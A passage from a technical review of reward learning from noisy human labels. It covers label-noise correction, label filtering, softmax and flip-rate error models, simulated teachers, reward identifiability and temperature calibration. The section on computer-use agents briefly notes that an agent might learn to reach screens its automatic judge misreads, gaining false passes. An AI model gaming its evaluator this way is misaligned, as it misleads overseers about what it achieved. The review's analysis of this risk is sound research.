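Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal policy, and they give an upper bound on the data needed. This bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². When the two error rates are equal, the factor is about 6 at 30% noise, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. When the rates add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. For rewards with more than two levels, the same correction uses the inverse of a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each level turns into each other level. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this model to continuous rewards.

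If the rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote, treating the most common reward for each state-action pair as correct and counting how often the others disagree. This requires each pair to have one fixed correct reward and several observations. With a 30% flip rate and five labels per pair, the estimate would average about 25%, because the wrong labels are sometimes in the majority. With one label per pair, the estimate would always be zero. Xu and colleagues' 500 labels covered a maze with up to 400 state-action pairs, so a majority vote would have been little use for estimating the error rate.

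The experiments used corrupted versions of the built-in rewards in games and control tasks, with no labels from people. On five Atari games, correcting the rewards with estimated noise rates raised average scores by 84.6% at a noise level of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. At 30%, the score in Carnival rose from 920 to 4,094, but the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

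Corrected labels can serve as a reward function, unlike the output of Advise. But when the labels come from a person judging moves, the corrected labels go out of date if the task changes, as TAMER's predictions do.

### Correcting the verdicts of an automatic judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied this correction to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. After each attempt at a task, a vision-language model looks at the final screenshot and gives a verdict of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The corrected reward is

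(verdict − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

If both error rates were 10%, a pass would be worth 1.125 and a fail −0.125. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated the rates separately for each operating system, using a third of their own tasks for which they knew the true outcomes.

The table shows success rates before training and after training a separate agent for each system with corrected rewards.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
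|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 43.2% |

The average gain was 12.6 percentage points, and corrected rewards did 5.1 points better than the judge's raw verdicts. The theory does not fully explain this second difference. Each attempt receives only one reward, at the end, so with fixed error rates the agent that succeeds most often also gets the most raw passes. The correction can therefore change which policy is best only because later rewards are discounted. With raw verdicts, an agent that fails quickly gets its occasional false passes sooner, when they are worth more, and the correction removes this incentive to fail quickly. The correction also changes the size of the training updates, which may account for some of the gain.

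Fixed error rates may also become inaccurate during training. If the agent learns to reach screens that the judge misreads, false passes become more common and the old correction is too weak. The judge is also a model that rates whole attempts, so the results are only indirect evidence about people labeling single actions.

### Filtering out suspect labels

Correction changes every label by a formula. Filtering instead tries to identify the particular labels that are wrong. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, added a filter to Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH. The filter is a second network, a classifier that predicts the label for any state-action pair. It works as follows:

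1. Before training starts, the classifier learns from a small set of labels known to be correct.
2. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores the noisy labels it receives.
3. At each update, the algorithm draws a batch of stored labels and calculates the classifier's loss on each. If the classifier predicts "good" with probability 0.9, a good label has a loss of 0.1 and a bad label a loss of 2.3.
4. The algorithm keeps the labels with the smallest losses. The share it keeps equals 1 minus the flip rate, so at 30% noise it keeps 70% of the batch.
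5. It flips a set number of the labels with the largest losses, on the grounds that if "bad" is wrong, "good" must be right.
6. Both the policy and the classifier then train on the kept and flipped labels.

Keeping the labels with small losses relies on the common finding that neural networks tend to learn the consistent pattern in their data before they memorize the exceptions. But a classifier that is wrong about some part of the task can flip correct labels there and then train on its own mistakes.

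Li and colleagues tested the method with a scripted teacher, a trained program that approved only the action it would have taken itself. They reversed its labels at random and ran each experiment ten times. The tasks were Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Door Key, where it fetches a key and goes through a door; and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft.

| Task | Size of clean set | Result at 30% noise | Result at 40% noise |
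|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 20 (25 at 40% noise) | Learned well | Learned, but unstable |
| Door Key | 12 | Better than Deep COACH | Better than Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander | 150 | Reached the success score | Best result, but below the success score |

One of the comparison agents, a version of Deep COACH, started with the same clean labels, so those labels alone don't explain the improvement. Without flipping, the method failed in Lunar Lander at both noise levels and in Door Key at 40% noise.

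The classifier also had to keep learning while the agent trained. In Cart Pole at 30% noise, the share of kept labels that were correct rose to about 95%. With the classifier frozen after its initial training, this share fell as the agent reached unfamiliar states. At 40% noise, the share dropped and fluctuated even when the classifier kept learning.

Li and colleagues found that plain Deep COACH could still learn Cart Pole at 40% noise, though slowly, if it had unlimited labels. Random flips multiply the average COACH update by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.2 at this noise level, so the average update still points in the right direction. Averaging out the noise takes roughly 25 times as many labels, the same factor as in Wang and colleagues' bound. With only 1,000 labels, Deep COACH got worse as training went on, probably because it reuses stored labels and so trained on the same mistakes repeatedly.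 Filtering is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as they usually are with human trainers.

The method requires the flip rate and a starting set of correct labels, which a real trainer may not provide. It uses the flip rate to decide how many labels to keep, whereas a symmetric loss needs no such estimate. The starting labels in the experiments were more informative than their number suggests, because the scripted teacher marked the best action in each sampled state as good and every other action as bad. When the starting labels also contained errors, the method still did well in Cart Pole at 10% and 20% noise but did worse at 30%.

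CANDERE-COACH produces a policy but no reward function. Li and colleagues also combined the filter with Deep TAMER, which learned Cart Pole at 30% noise but did noticeably worse at 40%. They did not compare filtering with Advise or with Wang and colleagues' correction, so it is unclear which method makes the best use of a limited number of labels.

The experiments used no human trainers, and Li and colleagues left both a human study and uneven noise to future work. Randomly flipped labels are relatively easy to filter out, because a mistaken label usually differs from the correct labels on similar moves. If a trainer makes the same mistake on every move of a certain kind, the wrong labels are consistent, and the classifier can learn them as correct.

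## Whether human errors cluster on close decisions

Under the softmax likelihood, people err mostly when two actions are worth nearly the same, whereas under a fixed flip rate they err just as often when one action is far better than the other.

In a state with two actions whose Q-values differ by D, the probability of a wrong label on either action under the softmax likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(D/α)). With α = 1, this is 0.475 when D = 0.1, 0.27 when D = 1 and 0.007 when D = 5. With a constant flip rate of 5%, the probability is 0.05 in all three cases.

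### A model with both kinds of error

A learner can allow for both by assuming that a person's judgment follows the softmax likelihood and that chance then reverses the label with probability ε. The better action gets a good label with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε) × logistic(D/α),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With more than two actions, π(a|s) takes the place of the logistic term. Setting ε to zero leaves only the temperature, and letting α approach zero leaves only the flip rate.

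The table compares the temperature alone with this mixture, using α = 1 and ε = 0.05. The penalty for a wrong label is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is how much the label lowers the log-likelihood.

| Gap D | Wrong labels, temperature alone | Cost of one | Wrong labels, mixture | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.7 | 47.8% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.3 | 29% | 1.2 |
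| 5 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 5.6% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10.0 | 5.0% | 3.0 |

The temperature-only model and the mixture nearly agree on close decisions. On easy ones, the loss from a wrong label keeps rising with the gap under the temperature-only model, while the mixture limits it to log(1/ε), or about 3.0. At a gap of 5, one wrong label offsets the effect of 148 correct labels on the estimate under the temperature-only model, and about 17 under the mixture.

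Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used this mixture to learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which is the same as a 5% flip rate because half of random answers are right by chance. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, even when one clip is far better.

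If they are right, a learner that assumes the temperature alone explains the errors will misjudge the rewards. Suppose the mixture in the table describes a trainer exactly, and the learner estimates each gap from many labels with α fixed at 1. It estimates a gap of 1 as 0.9, but gaps of 5 and 10 as 2.8 and 2.9, so an action twice as harmful as another can look about equally bad.

If the learner knows the rewards and estimates the temperature instead, errors on easy decisions raise its estimate. With equal numbers of labels at gaps of 1 and 5, the best-fitting temperature is about 1.6. The model then predicts that 35% of labels on the close decisions are wrong, but the trainer gets only 29% wrong.

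A learner that assumes flips when none occur makes the opposite mistake and overestimates the gap. If errors depend on the temperature alone, a trainer labels 90% of decisions correctly at a gap of 2.2. A learner that assumes a 5% flip rate would estimate this gap as 2.8. If the trainer is right at least 95% of the time, the learner has no finite estimate. A prior on the rewards would keep these estimates finite.

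### What the maze workers' failures were

The key-press maze study by Xu and colleagues is the obvious source of evidence on whether human errors cluster on close decisions. Its detection rates probably count missed presses as failures, although the paper doesn't state this.

The effect of removing inattentive workers supports this. At 1.5 seconds a move, detection of right moves rose from 56.6% to 74.1% when the researchers dropped the 22 of 87 people who had labeled fewer than half the moves. If each person counts equally, those 22 must have averaged about 5% on right moves and 6% on wrong moves. If the researchers had counted only labeled moves, someone pressing keys at random would score about 50% on both, and the removed workers could score so low only by pressing the wrong key nearly every time. It is much more likely that they rarely pressed anything. The same calculation gives between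 4% and 8% for the two faster versions.

The rates for the remaining workers therefore also include missed presses. Xu and colleagues describe the best detection rate for wrong moves, 53.4%, as only slightly better than random labeling and conclude that brain signals are more accurate. But the comparison favors their decoder, which labels every move, because a worker can be counted as wrong for giving no label.

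Some failures at the fastest pace probably came from late presses. At the slowest pace, the remaining workers took an average of 539 milliseconds to respond to a wrong move and 364 to respond to a right one. In the fastest version, a new move began every 500 milliseconds, so a typical "wrong" press would have come after the next move started. The recorded averages at this pace were only 203 and 177 milliseconds, which suggests that the software missed slow responses or credited them to a later move. Neither noise model describes these timing errors.

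The softmax likelihood also has trouble explaining why these workers detected wrong moves less reliably than right ones at every pace. In any state, it gives the best action a good label with probability π(best) and a wrong action a bad label with probability 1 − π(wrong). Since the probabilities in a state add up to one, 1 − π(wrong) is at least as large as π(best), so the model predicts that people detect wrong moves at least as reliably as right ones. A model with a single flip rate predicts equal detection, so it doesn't fit either. If workers responded more slowly to wrong moves and missed more presses as a result, that could explain the difference without either model being wrong about the judgments.

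None of this shows whether errors cluster on close decisions. Xu and colleagues averaged over all the right moves and all the wrong moves, so they mixed serious mistakes with trivial ones.

### Which mistakes the brain-signal decoder missed

For the recordings of brain activity, Xu and colleagues also calculated the decoder's accuracy for each state-action pair, averaged over people. The mean was 75% for both right and wrong moves, but the standard deviation across pairs was 13 percentage points for wrong moves and 7 for right ones, a statistically significant difference in variance (p = 0.023). They took this as a sign that some errors are easier to detect than others.

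Part of this difference would be due to chance if each wrong move had fewer recordings than each right one. At an accuracy of 75%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 13 percentage points with about 11 recordings per pair, and 7 points with about 38.

Comparing two kinds of wrong action gives more direct evidence. In 37 of the 71 state-action pairs with a wrong action, the agent moved to a wrong square, and in the other 34 it wrongly stayed where it was. The decoder was right 77% of the time for the first kind and 72% for the second. Nine of the ten wrong actions it detected best were moves, which would happen about 1% of the time if the kind of error made no difference to detection.

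Staying put wastes one move, while going the wrong way usually wastes two. In the earlier example of a square three moves from the target, staying put would have a Q-value of 0.73, between 0.81 for the right move and 0.66 for stepping away. Staying put is therefore the closer decision, and a temperature predicts its lower accuracy. But the predicted difference is larger than the observed one. If the two-action formula gave 72% for staying put, it would give about 86% for stepping away. Adding a flip rate of 20% lowers the second figure to 78%, close to the observed 77%. This is weak support for the mixture, because two adjustable parameters can easily match two percentages. The moves also looked different, since the agent blinked on the screen when it hit a wall.

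The decoder's accuracy reflects the person's mistakes as well as its own. If the person's errors follow a temperature and the decoder reverses labels at a constant rate, the labels follow the mixture exactly. But a very bad move may produce a stronger brain response than a slightly bad one. The decoder would then fail more often on close decisions even if the person judged every move correctly. The researchers compared the decoder's labels with the right moves and didn't record what each person thought, so these data can't separate the person's errors from the decoder's.

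### People who knew the rewards

To tell whether a decision is close, researchers need to know the rewards the person is judging by. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people the rewards of a delivery game as amounts of money. Each person practiced the game, chose the better clip in 40 to 50 pairs and then answered questions about the task. The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

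One model of how people choose between clips scores each clip by adding up its rewards. Another scores it by regret, which for a single action is the best Q-value in the state minus the Q-value of the action taken. For a wrong action in a two-action state, regret is the gap D. Both models use the logistic function to turn the difference between two clips' scores into a choice probability. The average log loss in predicting people's answers was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with summed rewards and 0.69 with guessing.

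This supports measuring closeness by Q-values instead of immediate rewards. It also means that a judgment that looks badly wrong may be correct by a different criterion. For example, a clip can earn little money but end next to the destination, and someone who prefers it has made no mistake if they are judging the quality of the driving.

The lower loss doesn't show whether errors disappear when the gap is large. The dataset is also poorly suited to studying gross errors, because Knox and colleagues removed people who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one or who did badly on the questions. Removing them is sensible for learning a reward, but it discards some of the people most likely to make errors on easy decisions.

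In Loftin and colleagues' rat-chasing task, 8.5% of volunteers' labels and 3.4% of online workers' labels were wrong even though the right direction was obvious, which suggests that people do make errors on easy decisions. However, a temperature model can produce the same error rates if every gap is about 2.4α for volunteers and 3.3α for online workers, so a task in which all decisions are similarly easy can't distinguish the two models.

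Overall error rates also don't show whether errors cluster on close decisions. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which combines preferences from groups of people, cites an earlier study in which people's error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. A rate of 25%, for example, could come from flips on every kind of decision or from decisions with a typical gap of 1.1α.

### How simulated teachers make mistakes

Because human labels are slow to collect, researchers usually test methods on programs that imitate human error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, published a widely reused version for comparisons between two clips of behavior. The simulated teacher knows the true reward and works as follows:

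1. If neither clip earns enough reward, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls the clips equal.
3. Otherwise, it chooses a clip with softmax probabilities based on the total rewards. It can also give more weight to the end of each clip, to imitate a short-sighted person.
4. It reverses its choice with probability ε.

The last two steps together produce the mixture. But Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time in their tests to isolate its effect. The "Stoc" teacher has a rationality coefficient β of 1 and never reverses its answers, while the "Mistake" teacher always identifies the better clip and then reverses 10% of its answers. They acknowledge that perhaps no single setting matches real people.

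Two existing methods learned well from accurate labels but often did poorly with both of these teachers. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability slightly below 1 for each observed label, and found that it didn't help. Smoothing is not a substitute for the mixture, because even with targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss on a wrong label at a gap of 5 would still be about 4.8.

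Later results suggest that flips do more damage. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button. One existing method succeeded 71.8% of the time with temperature noise. Another, trained for longer, succeeded 16.0% of the time with 10% flips and 2.3% with 15% flips. These results aren't directly comparable because the methods and training times differed. They also don't report how many labels the temperature noise made wrong, so the flips may have done more damage by producing more errors.

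Cao and colleagues' own method starts from an approximate reward and learns a correction. When a person had written the starting reward, the method reached 98.8% with 10% flips but only 46.0% with 15% flips. They also tested it with five volunteers, but displayed each clip's total reward above the video as a guide, so the volunteers' answers are less useful as evidence about unaided human error.

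The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the noise model to good-or-bad labels, which simulated users give to single clips. Each clip gets a score between 0 and 1, and the correct label is good if the score is above 0.5. With temperature noise, the probability of a good label is logistic(β × (score − 0.5)).

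At β = 1, a clip with a perfect score has only a 62% chance of a good label. The error rate falls from 50% for the closest decisions to 38% for the clearest, so the errors barely cluster on close decisions. At the second noise level, β = 0.5, the clearest clips get the wrong label 44% of the time.

Each label received one of five kinds of noise, chosen at random. The noise changed 16% of labels at the lower level and 28% at the higher one. Temperature noise must account for at least 7.6 of the 16 percentage points. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that their method kept most of its advantage at both levels, but this is little evidence about errors that are concentrated on close decisions. They leave tests with human labels to future work.

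Other researchers test only one kind of error. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses temperature noise, with β set so that about 95% of answers agree with the true reward. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the flipping teacher and the teacher that calls similar clips equal. *Crowd-PrefRL* is an exception because its simulated users mix β values from 0.1 to 10 with flip rates of up to 20%.

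The kind of error can affect which methods look good. A filter that discards labels with a high loss, like the one in CANDERE-COACH, works best against flips. At a gap of 5, a wrong label has a loss of 5.0 and a correct one has a loss of 0.007, so the two are easy to tell apart once the model is roughly right. At a gap of 0.1, the losses are 0.74 and 0.64, so the filter would discard many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

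In a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues got better results by asking about the pairs the model was least certain about, even though the simulated teacher called more of these pairs equal. If human errors cluster on close decisions, a real person would make more mistakes on these pairs. A test that only flips labels at random would leave out these extra mistakes and overstate the benefit of asking about uncertain pairs.

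Simulated teachers also leave out errors that people repeat. They draw each mistake independently, so asking for the same label again helps correct mistakes. A person who misunderstands the task may give the same wrong label every time, and neither a temperature nor a flip rate accounts for that.

### An experiment that could decide

To test this directly, researchers could have people label single actions in a task where every Q-value is known. As in the delivery game, participants would first learn the rewards and show that they understood them. The actions would range from near ties to disasters, half of them right and half wrong. Participants could take as long as they liked, because most of the maze workers said they needed at least 1.5 seconds a move. The researchers would record wrong labels separately from missing ones and keep everyone's data, including data from people who labeled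 a disastrous action good.

They would then plot the error rate against the gap. As the gap grows, the error rate should fall towards zero under a temperature alone, stay flat under a flip rate alone, and fall but level off at ε under the mixture. The test could be small. If the labels on close decisions implied α = 1, 200 labels at a gap of 5 should contain about one error under the temperature alone and about 11 under the mixture with a 5% flip rate.

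An average flip rate of 5% could mean that everyone flips one label in 20 or that one person in ten answers at random. In the second case, a learner should estimate a separate flip rate for each person. To distinguish the two cases, each person would need to label the same actions several times. Repeated labels would also reveal consistent mistakes, which would otherwise look like flips.

For brain signals, the same participants could wear electrodes and press a key about a second after each move, once the decoder has the signal it needs. Comparing the key presses with the right answers would measure human error, and comparing the decoder's output with the key presses would measure decoder error. Plotting both error rates against the gap would show whether the decoder, the person or both do worse on close decisions.

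## What labels reveal about the reward and the temperature

Suppose the softmax likelihood were exactly right, and a person labelled every move in every square of the maze thousands of times. The share of good labels on each move would settle at π(a|s), and its logarithm is

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α.

The labels can determine only this ratio, no matter how many there are. They don't determine the size of α or how Q-values compare across states.

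### The scale of the reward

If one of two actions in a state gets a good label 80% of the time, its Q-value is higher by α log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39α, where α is the temperature. A careful person (α = 0.1) judging a gap of 0.139 and a careless person (α = 1) judging a gap of 1.39 would therefore give good labels at the same rate. Across the whole task, multiplying every reward and the temperature by 10 also multiplies Q and V by 10. The ratio of each gap to the temperature stays the same, so more labels can't determine the scale of the rewards or the temperature.

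The ambiguity is harmless if all the labels come from one person and the aim is only to find the best policy, because multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the stronger result that a learner with unlimited demonstrations ranks all policies correctly even if it assumes the wrong temperature. The result carries over to labels that follow the softmax likelihood, because these labels reveal the same probabilities.

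Skalse and Abate show that if only the best policy matters and the Q-values come from the ordinary Bellman equation, it is enough for the person to take the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. The person's choices don't have to follow the soft-optimal formula. Labels meet this condition only if the probabilities of "good" add up to one in each state, and they add up to more than one when a person approves two equally good moves nearly every time.

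The scale does matter when a designer adds the learned reward to another reward. Xu and colleagues add theirs to the game's own reward, with a weight that starts at 3. Fitting the same labels with α = 2 instead of α = 1 would double the learned reward, which has the same effect as starting the weight at 6.

The temperature α also matters when a learner pools labels from several people. Suppose two people agree that every mistake carries a penalty of 1, but α is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second. The first labels correctly 88% of the time and the second 62%. A learner that assumes α = 1 for both infers a penalty of 2 from the first person's labels and 0.5 from the second's. If the first person labelled only moves near lava and the second only moves near water, the learner would conclude that lava is four times as bad as water, and an agent that had to risk one of them could choose the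 wrong route.

Pooling different kinds of feedback causes the same problem. Following Jeon and colleagues, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, as choices from a set of options. The kinds can be combined because they share a formula, but a person who compares two finished routes accurately may steer badly, so each kind may need its own temperature.

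### The level of the Q-values in each state

Adding any function of the state, c(s), to every Q-value in s raises V(s) by the same amount, so Q(s, a) − V(s) and the label probabilities don't change. Xu and colleagues rely on this when they shift the Q-values in each square.

The reward does change. Garg and colleagues prove that the IQ-Learn formula, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], gives exactly one reward for each Q-function, so it adds no ambiguity of its own, but it carries over any that Q already has. The shifted Q-values give

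r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)].

Researchers call this change potential-based shaping, a term that Skalse and Abate trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The usual formula has a potential Φ(s) in place of −c(s).

Shaping doesn't affect which policy is best, because the extra terms cancel along any route. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra reward adds up to

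c(s₀) − γc(s₁) + γ(c(s₁) − γc(s₂)) + … = c(s₀).

Every policy that starts in s₀ gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends, c must be zero in the final state, or the total would depend on when the agent finishes.

In a maze with 100 squares and four moves in each, the reward has 400 values. The four probabilities in each square add up to one, so the labels fix only three independent probabilities per square, or 300 in total. This leaves the 100 values of c(s) undetermined, along with the temperature.

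### When the maze changes

The extra terms cancel only if each move leads to the same state as it did when the learner computed the reward. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, give an extreme example in which the reward log π(a|s) explains the behaviour perfectly with α fixed at 1. At other temperatures, the equivalent reward is α log π(a|s), which comes from choosing c(s) = −V(s).

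Suppose the temperature is close to zero, so that this reward is close to the amount by which each move falls short of the best one. In the earlier example, three squares from the target, a step towards it earns about 0 and a step away earns 0.66 − 0.81, or about −0.15. Someone then builds a wall across the direct route, so a step towards the target leaves the agent where it is. With the true reward, the agent would take a detour to the target, because pushing at the wall earns nothing. But the learned reward still gives about 0 for pushing at the wall, the most any move can earn, and the detour begins with a loss of about 0.15, so the agent keeps pushing at the wall.

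Skalse and Abate show that a reward inferred using any of the standard models of behaviour may fail when the transition rule or the discount changes. Changing where the agent starts causes no problem. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward that explains the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so the ambiguity also doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the original maze.

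An error in the assumed discount can be just as damaging, even if the maze stays the same. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as they had presumed it would in their 2022 paper. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount, the distance between the true and the learned reward can reach 0.5, which means they are nearly unrelated. The same is true of small errors in the transition rule.

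This is because the labels do not limit c(s). Suppose the true discount is 0.90, the learner assumes 0.91, and its reward includes c = −1,000 in one square. The extra terms cancel at a discount of 0.91, but at 0.90 they leave a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for entering that square, which is ten times the reward for reaching the target. A learner biased towards small rewards would avoid such a large c, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of these failures. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a very wide range of behavioural models can be this sensitive.

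Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the estimated probabilities can nearly reverse the learned reward. Such errors arise by chance when labels are limited. If the true probabilities of two moves are 0.51 and 0.49, it takes about 10,000 labels to tell with reasonable confidence which is better. Choosing the wrong move lowers the reward by 0.04α, which can be a large loss if the person is careless and α is therefore high.

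### Assumptions that select one reward

To get a single reward function, a learner needs an assumption that the labels can't test. IQ-Learn penalizes large rewards, for example in proportion to their squares. Garg and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty leaves only one solution, and they report that the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones. They fix the temperature at 1, so the method doesn't recover the reward's scale.

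Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that explain a given policy. If α and γ are known, they are exactly

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where f can be any function of the state. Each choice of f amounts to a different guess at the soft value. Belomestny and colleagues select one reward by least squares, giving more weight to the states and actions that the expert reaches often. They present it as a standard representative of the possible rewards, without claiming that it is the true one.

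Van der Laan and colleagues instead assume that the rewards in each state average zero. The average can weight all actions equally or put all its weight on one reference action, which then earns zero in every state. They prove that this assumption leaves exactly one reward function for a given discount and transition rule.

Staying put in the maze could be the reference action. If it earns nothing, its Q-value is γV(s), because the agent is still in s one step later. Substituting this into the formula for log π gives

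V(s) = −α log π(stay|s) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the soft value of a square is 6.9α if staying put there gets a good label half the time and 23α if it gets one a tenth of the time. Substituting these values for f in Belomestny and colleagues' formula gives the reward for every other move.

If the true reward for staying in some square is −1, this calculation makes the soft value there 10 too high. The learned reward is then also 10 too high for leaving the square and 9 too low for entering it. These errors cancel in the original maze but may not in a new one.

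For larger tasks, van der Laan and colleagues estimate π with an ordinary classifier and find the soft values by repeated regression. Their method learns from actions someone took, so with good-or-bad labels, the first step would have to fit π using the softmax likelihood instead.

Collecting labels in several mazes reduces the ambiguity without assuming the reward for any action. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several rewards possible, while feedback from others can rule some of them out. In the example with the wall, a person would label pushing at it bad, which contradicts a reward that makes pushing the best move. Their algorithm first chooses the environments that rule out the most rewards, then the questions to ask in each. With the same amount of feedback, it led to better behaviour in new environments than spreading the questions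 evenly.

### Ways to choose the temperature

Researchers often set the temperature by hand. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work usually set the rationality coefficient, β = 1/α, to 1 or to another fixed value for every kind of feedback. If the reward can take any scale, researchers can't choose the temperature by testing which value best predicts new labels, because every temperature can predict them equally well.

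A learner can estimate the temperature once something else fixes the scale. One general method is expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the reward at the current temperature and updating the temperature to fit that estimate. Suppose the first of two actions is either better by 1 or worse by 1, with even odds, and has eight good labels and two bad ones:

1. Starting from α = 1, the probability that the first action is better is 0.998.
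2. The expected number of correct labels is therefore about 7.99 out of 10. The temperature at which a person would get that share right is 0.73.
3. Repeating both steps gives α = 0.72, after which the estimate barely changes.

If the gap were 2 instead of 1, the estimated temperature would be 1.44. The method measures temperature relative to an assumed reward scale, so it can't determine that scale.

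Calibration fixes the scale by telling people the reward. Ghosal and colleagues ask a person for feedback on tasks with known rewards, choose the β that makes the answers most probable, and then use that β to infer an unknown reward. In simulations with four known rewards and five questions about each, the average error in β was about 0.05.

The method has been tested on demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but it would also work for good-or-bad labels. If a person gave 100 labels at a known reward gap of 1 and got 80 right, the estimate of β would be 1.39 with a standard error of 0.25. The labels should cover several gaps, because at a single gap random label flips can't be distinguished from a higher temperature (a lower β). The estimate applies to a new task only if the person is as careful there and the rewards are on the same scale.

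### The cost of a wrong temperature

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people in 10-by-10 grids where each cell had one of four colours. The reward for each colour was unknown, but the squared rewards added up to 1, which fixed the scale. After five pieces of feedback, the learner planned with its average estimate of the reward. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, using the calibrated β gave much better policies than assuming β = 1, and nearly as good as those from using the true value.

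Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose two opposite rewards are equally likely, each with a gap of 1, and the person's first label is wrong. If the learner assumes β = 1, the true reward still has a probability of 27%, so it still influences the average. If the learner assumes β = 10, that probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the agent acts on the mistake. Underestimating β mostly makes the learner slower to reach a conclusion.

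Ghosal and colleagues support this with a proof that if a person makes no mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on the reward. If two candidate rewards have gaps of 0.5 and 1 and the first is the true one, a correct choice is still more probable under the second. Correct choices are more probable under the true reward than under its opposite at any positive β, so the advice to err on the low side is still reasonable.

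Their results include two exceptions to this advice. Underestimating β made the estimated reward values less accurate, even when the resulting policy was about as good. This inaccuracy matters if the learned reward will be added to another. Underestimating β can also lead the learner to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the learner assumed 1 for both. It therefore underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons, and using the correct β to choose the questions made a large difference.

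These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong temperature does no harm, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a learned reward that can grow or shrink to make up for the error. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and a reward of fixed size. If the assumed temperature implies few mistakes but the feedback contains many, the learner can't fit them by shrinking every gap in reward between options. It can only fit them with a reward that makes those particular options nearly equal, which may distort its estimates elsewhere.

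Calibration also helped with some mistakes that a temperature doesn't describe. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense part of an experience. On a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one, regret averaged 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the calibrated value and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Calibration didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen.

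Seven people then took part in a study. For each of five known rewards, they gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. The researchers calibrated β on four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth.

| Feedback | Effect of calibration compared with β = 1 | p-value |
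|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Better | 0.0001 |

People made almost no mistakes in the comparisons, so calibration had little to correct. The researchers calculated their error bars from 35 trials, five per person. If the significance tests also treated these trials as independent, the p-values are probably too low.

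## Learning from imperfect and failed demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that calibrating the temperature can help a learner treat clumsy demonstrations as noise. A person can also mark which attempts failed, giving one label to a whole demonstration instead of a single action. Researchers disagree about whether to average bad demonstrations out, discard them or use them as evidence of what to avoid.

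Averaging over demonstrations works as long as most of them show good behaviour. Suppose a robot can take a safe route or one that ends in a collision, and seven of ten demonstrations take the safe route. The soft-optimal policy that best fits them still collides three times in ten, but the fitted rewards favour the safe route by α log(7/3), or about 0.85α, where α is the policy's temperature. An agent that maximizes this reward always takes the route most demonstrations took, so it never collides here but would always collide if seven of the ten demonstrations had.

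Discarding the failures prevents that, but experts rarely visit dangerous places, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those places are.

### Moving away from failures

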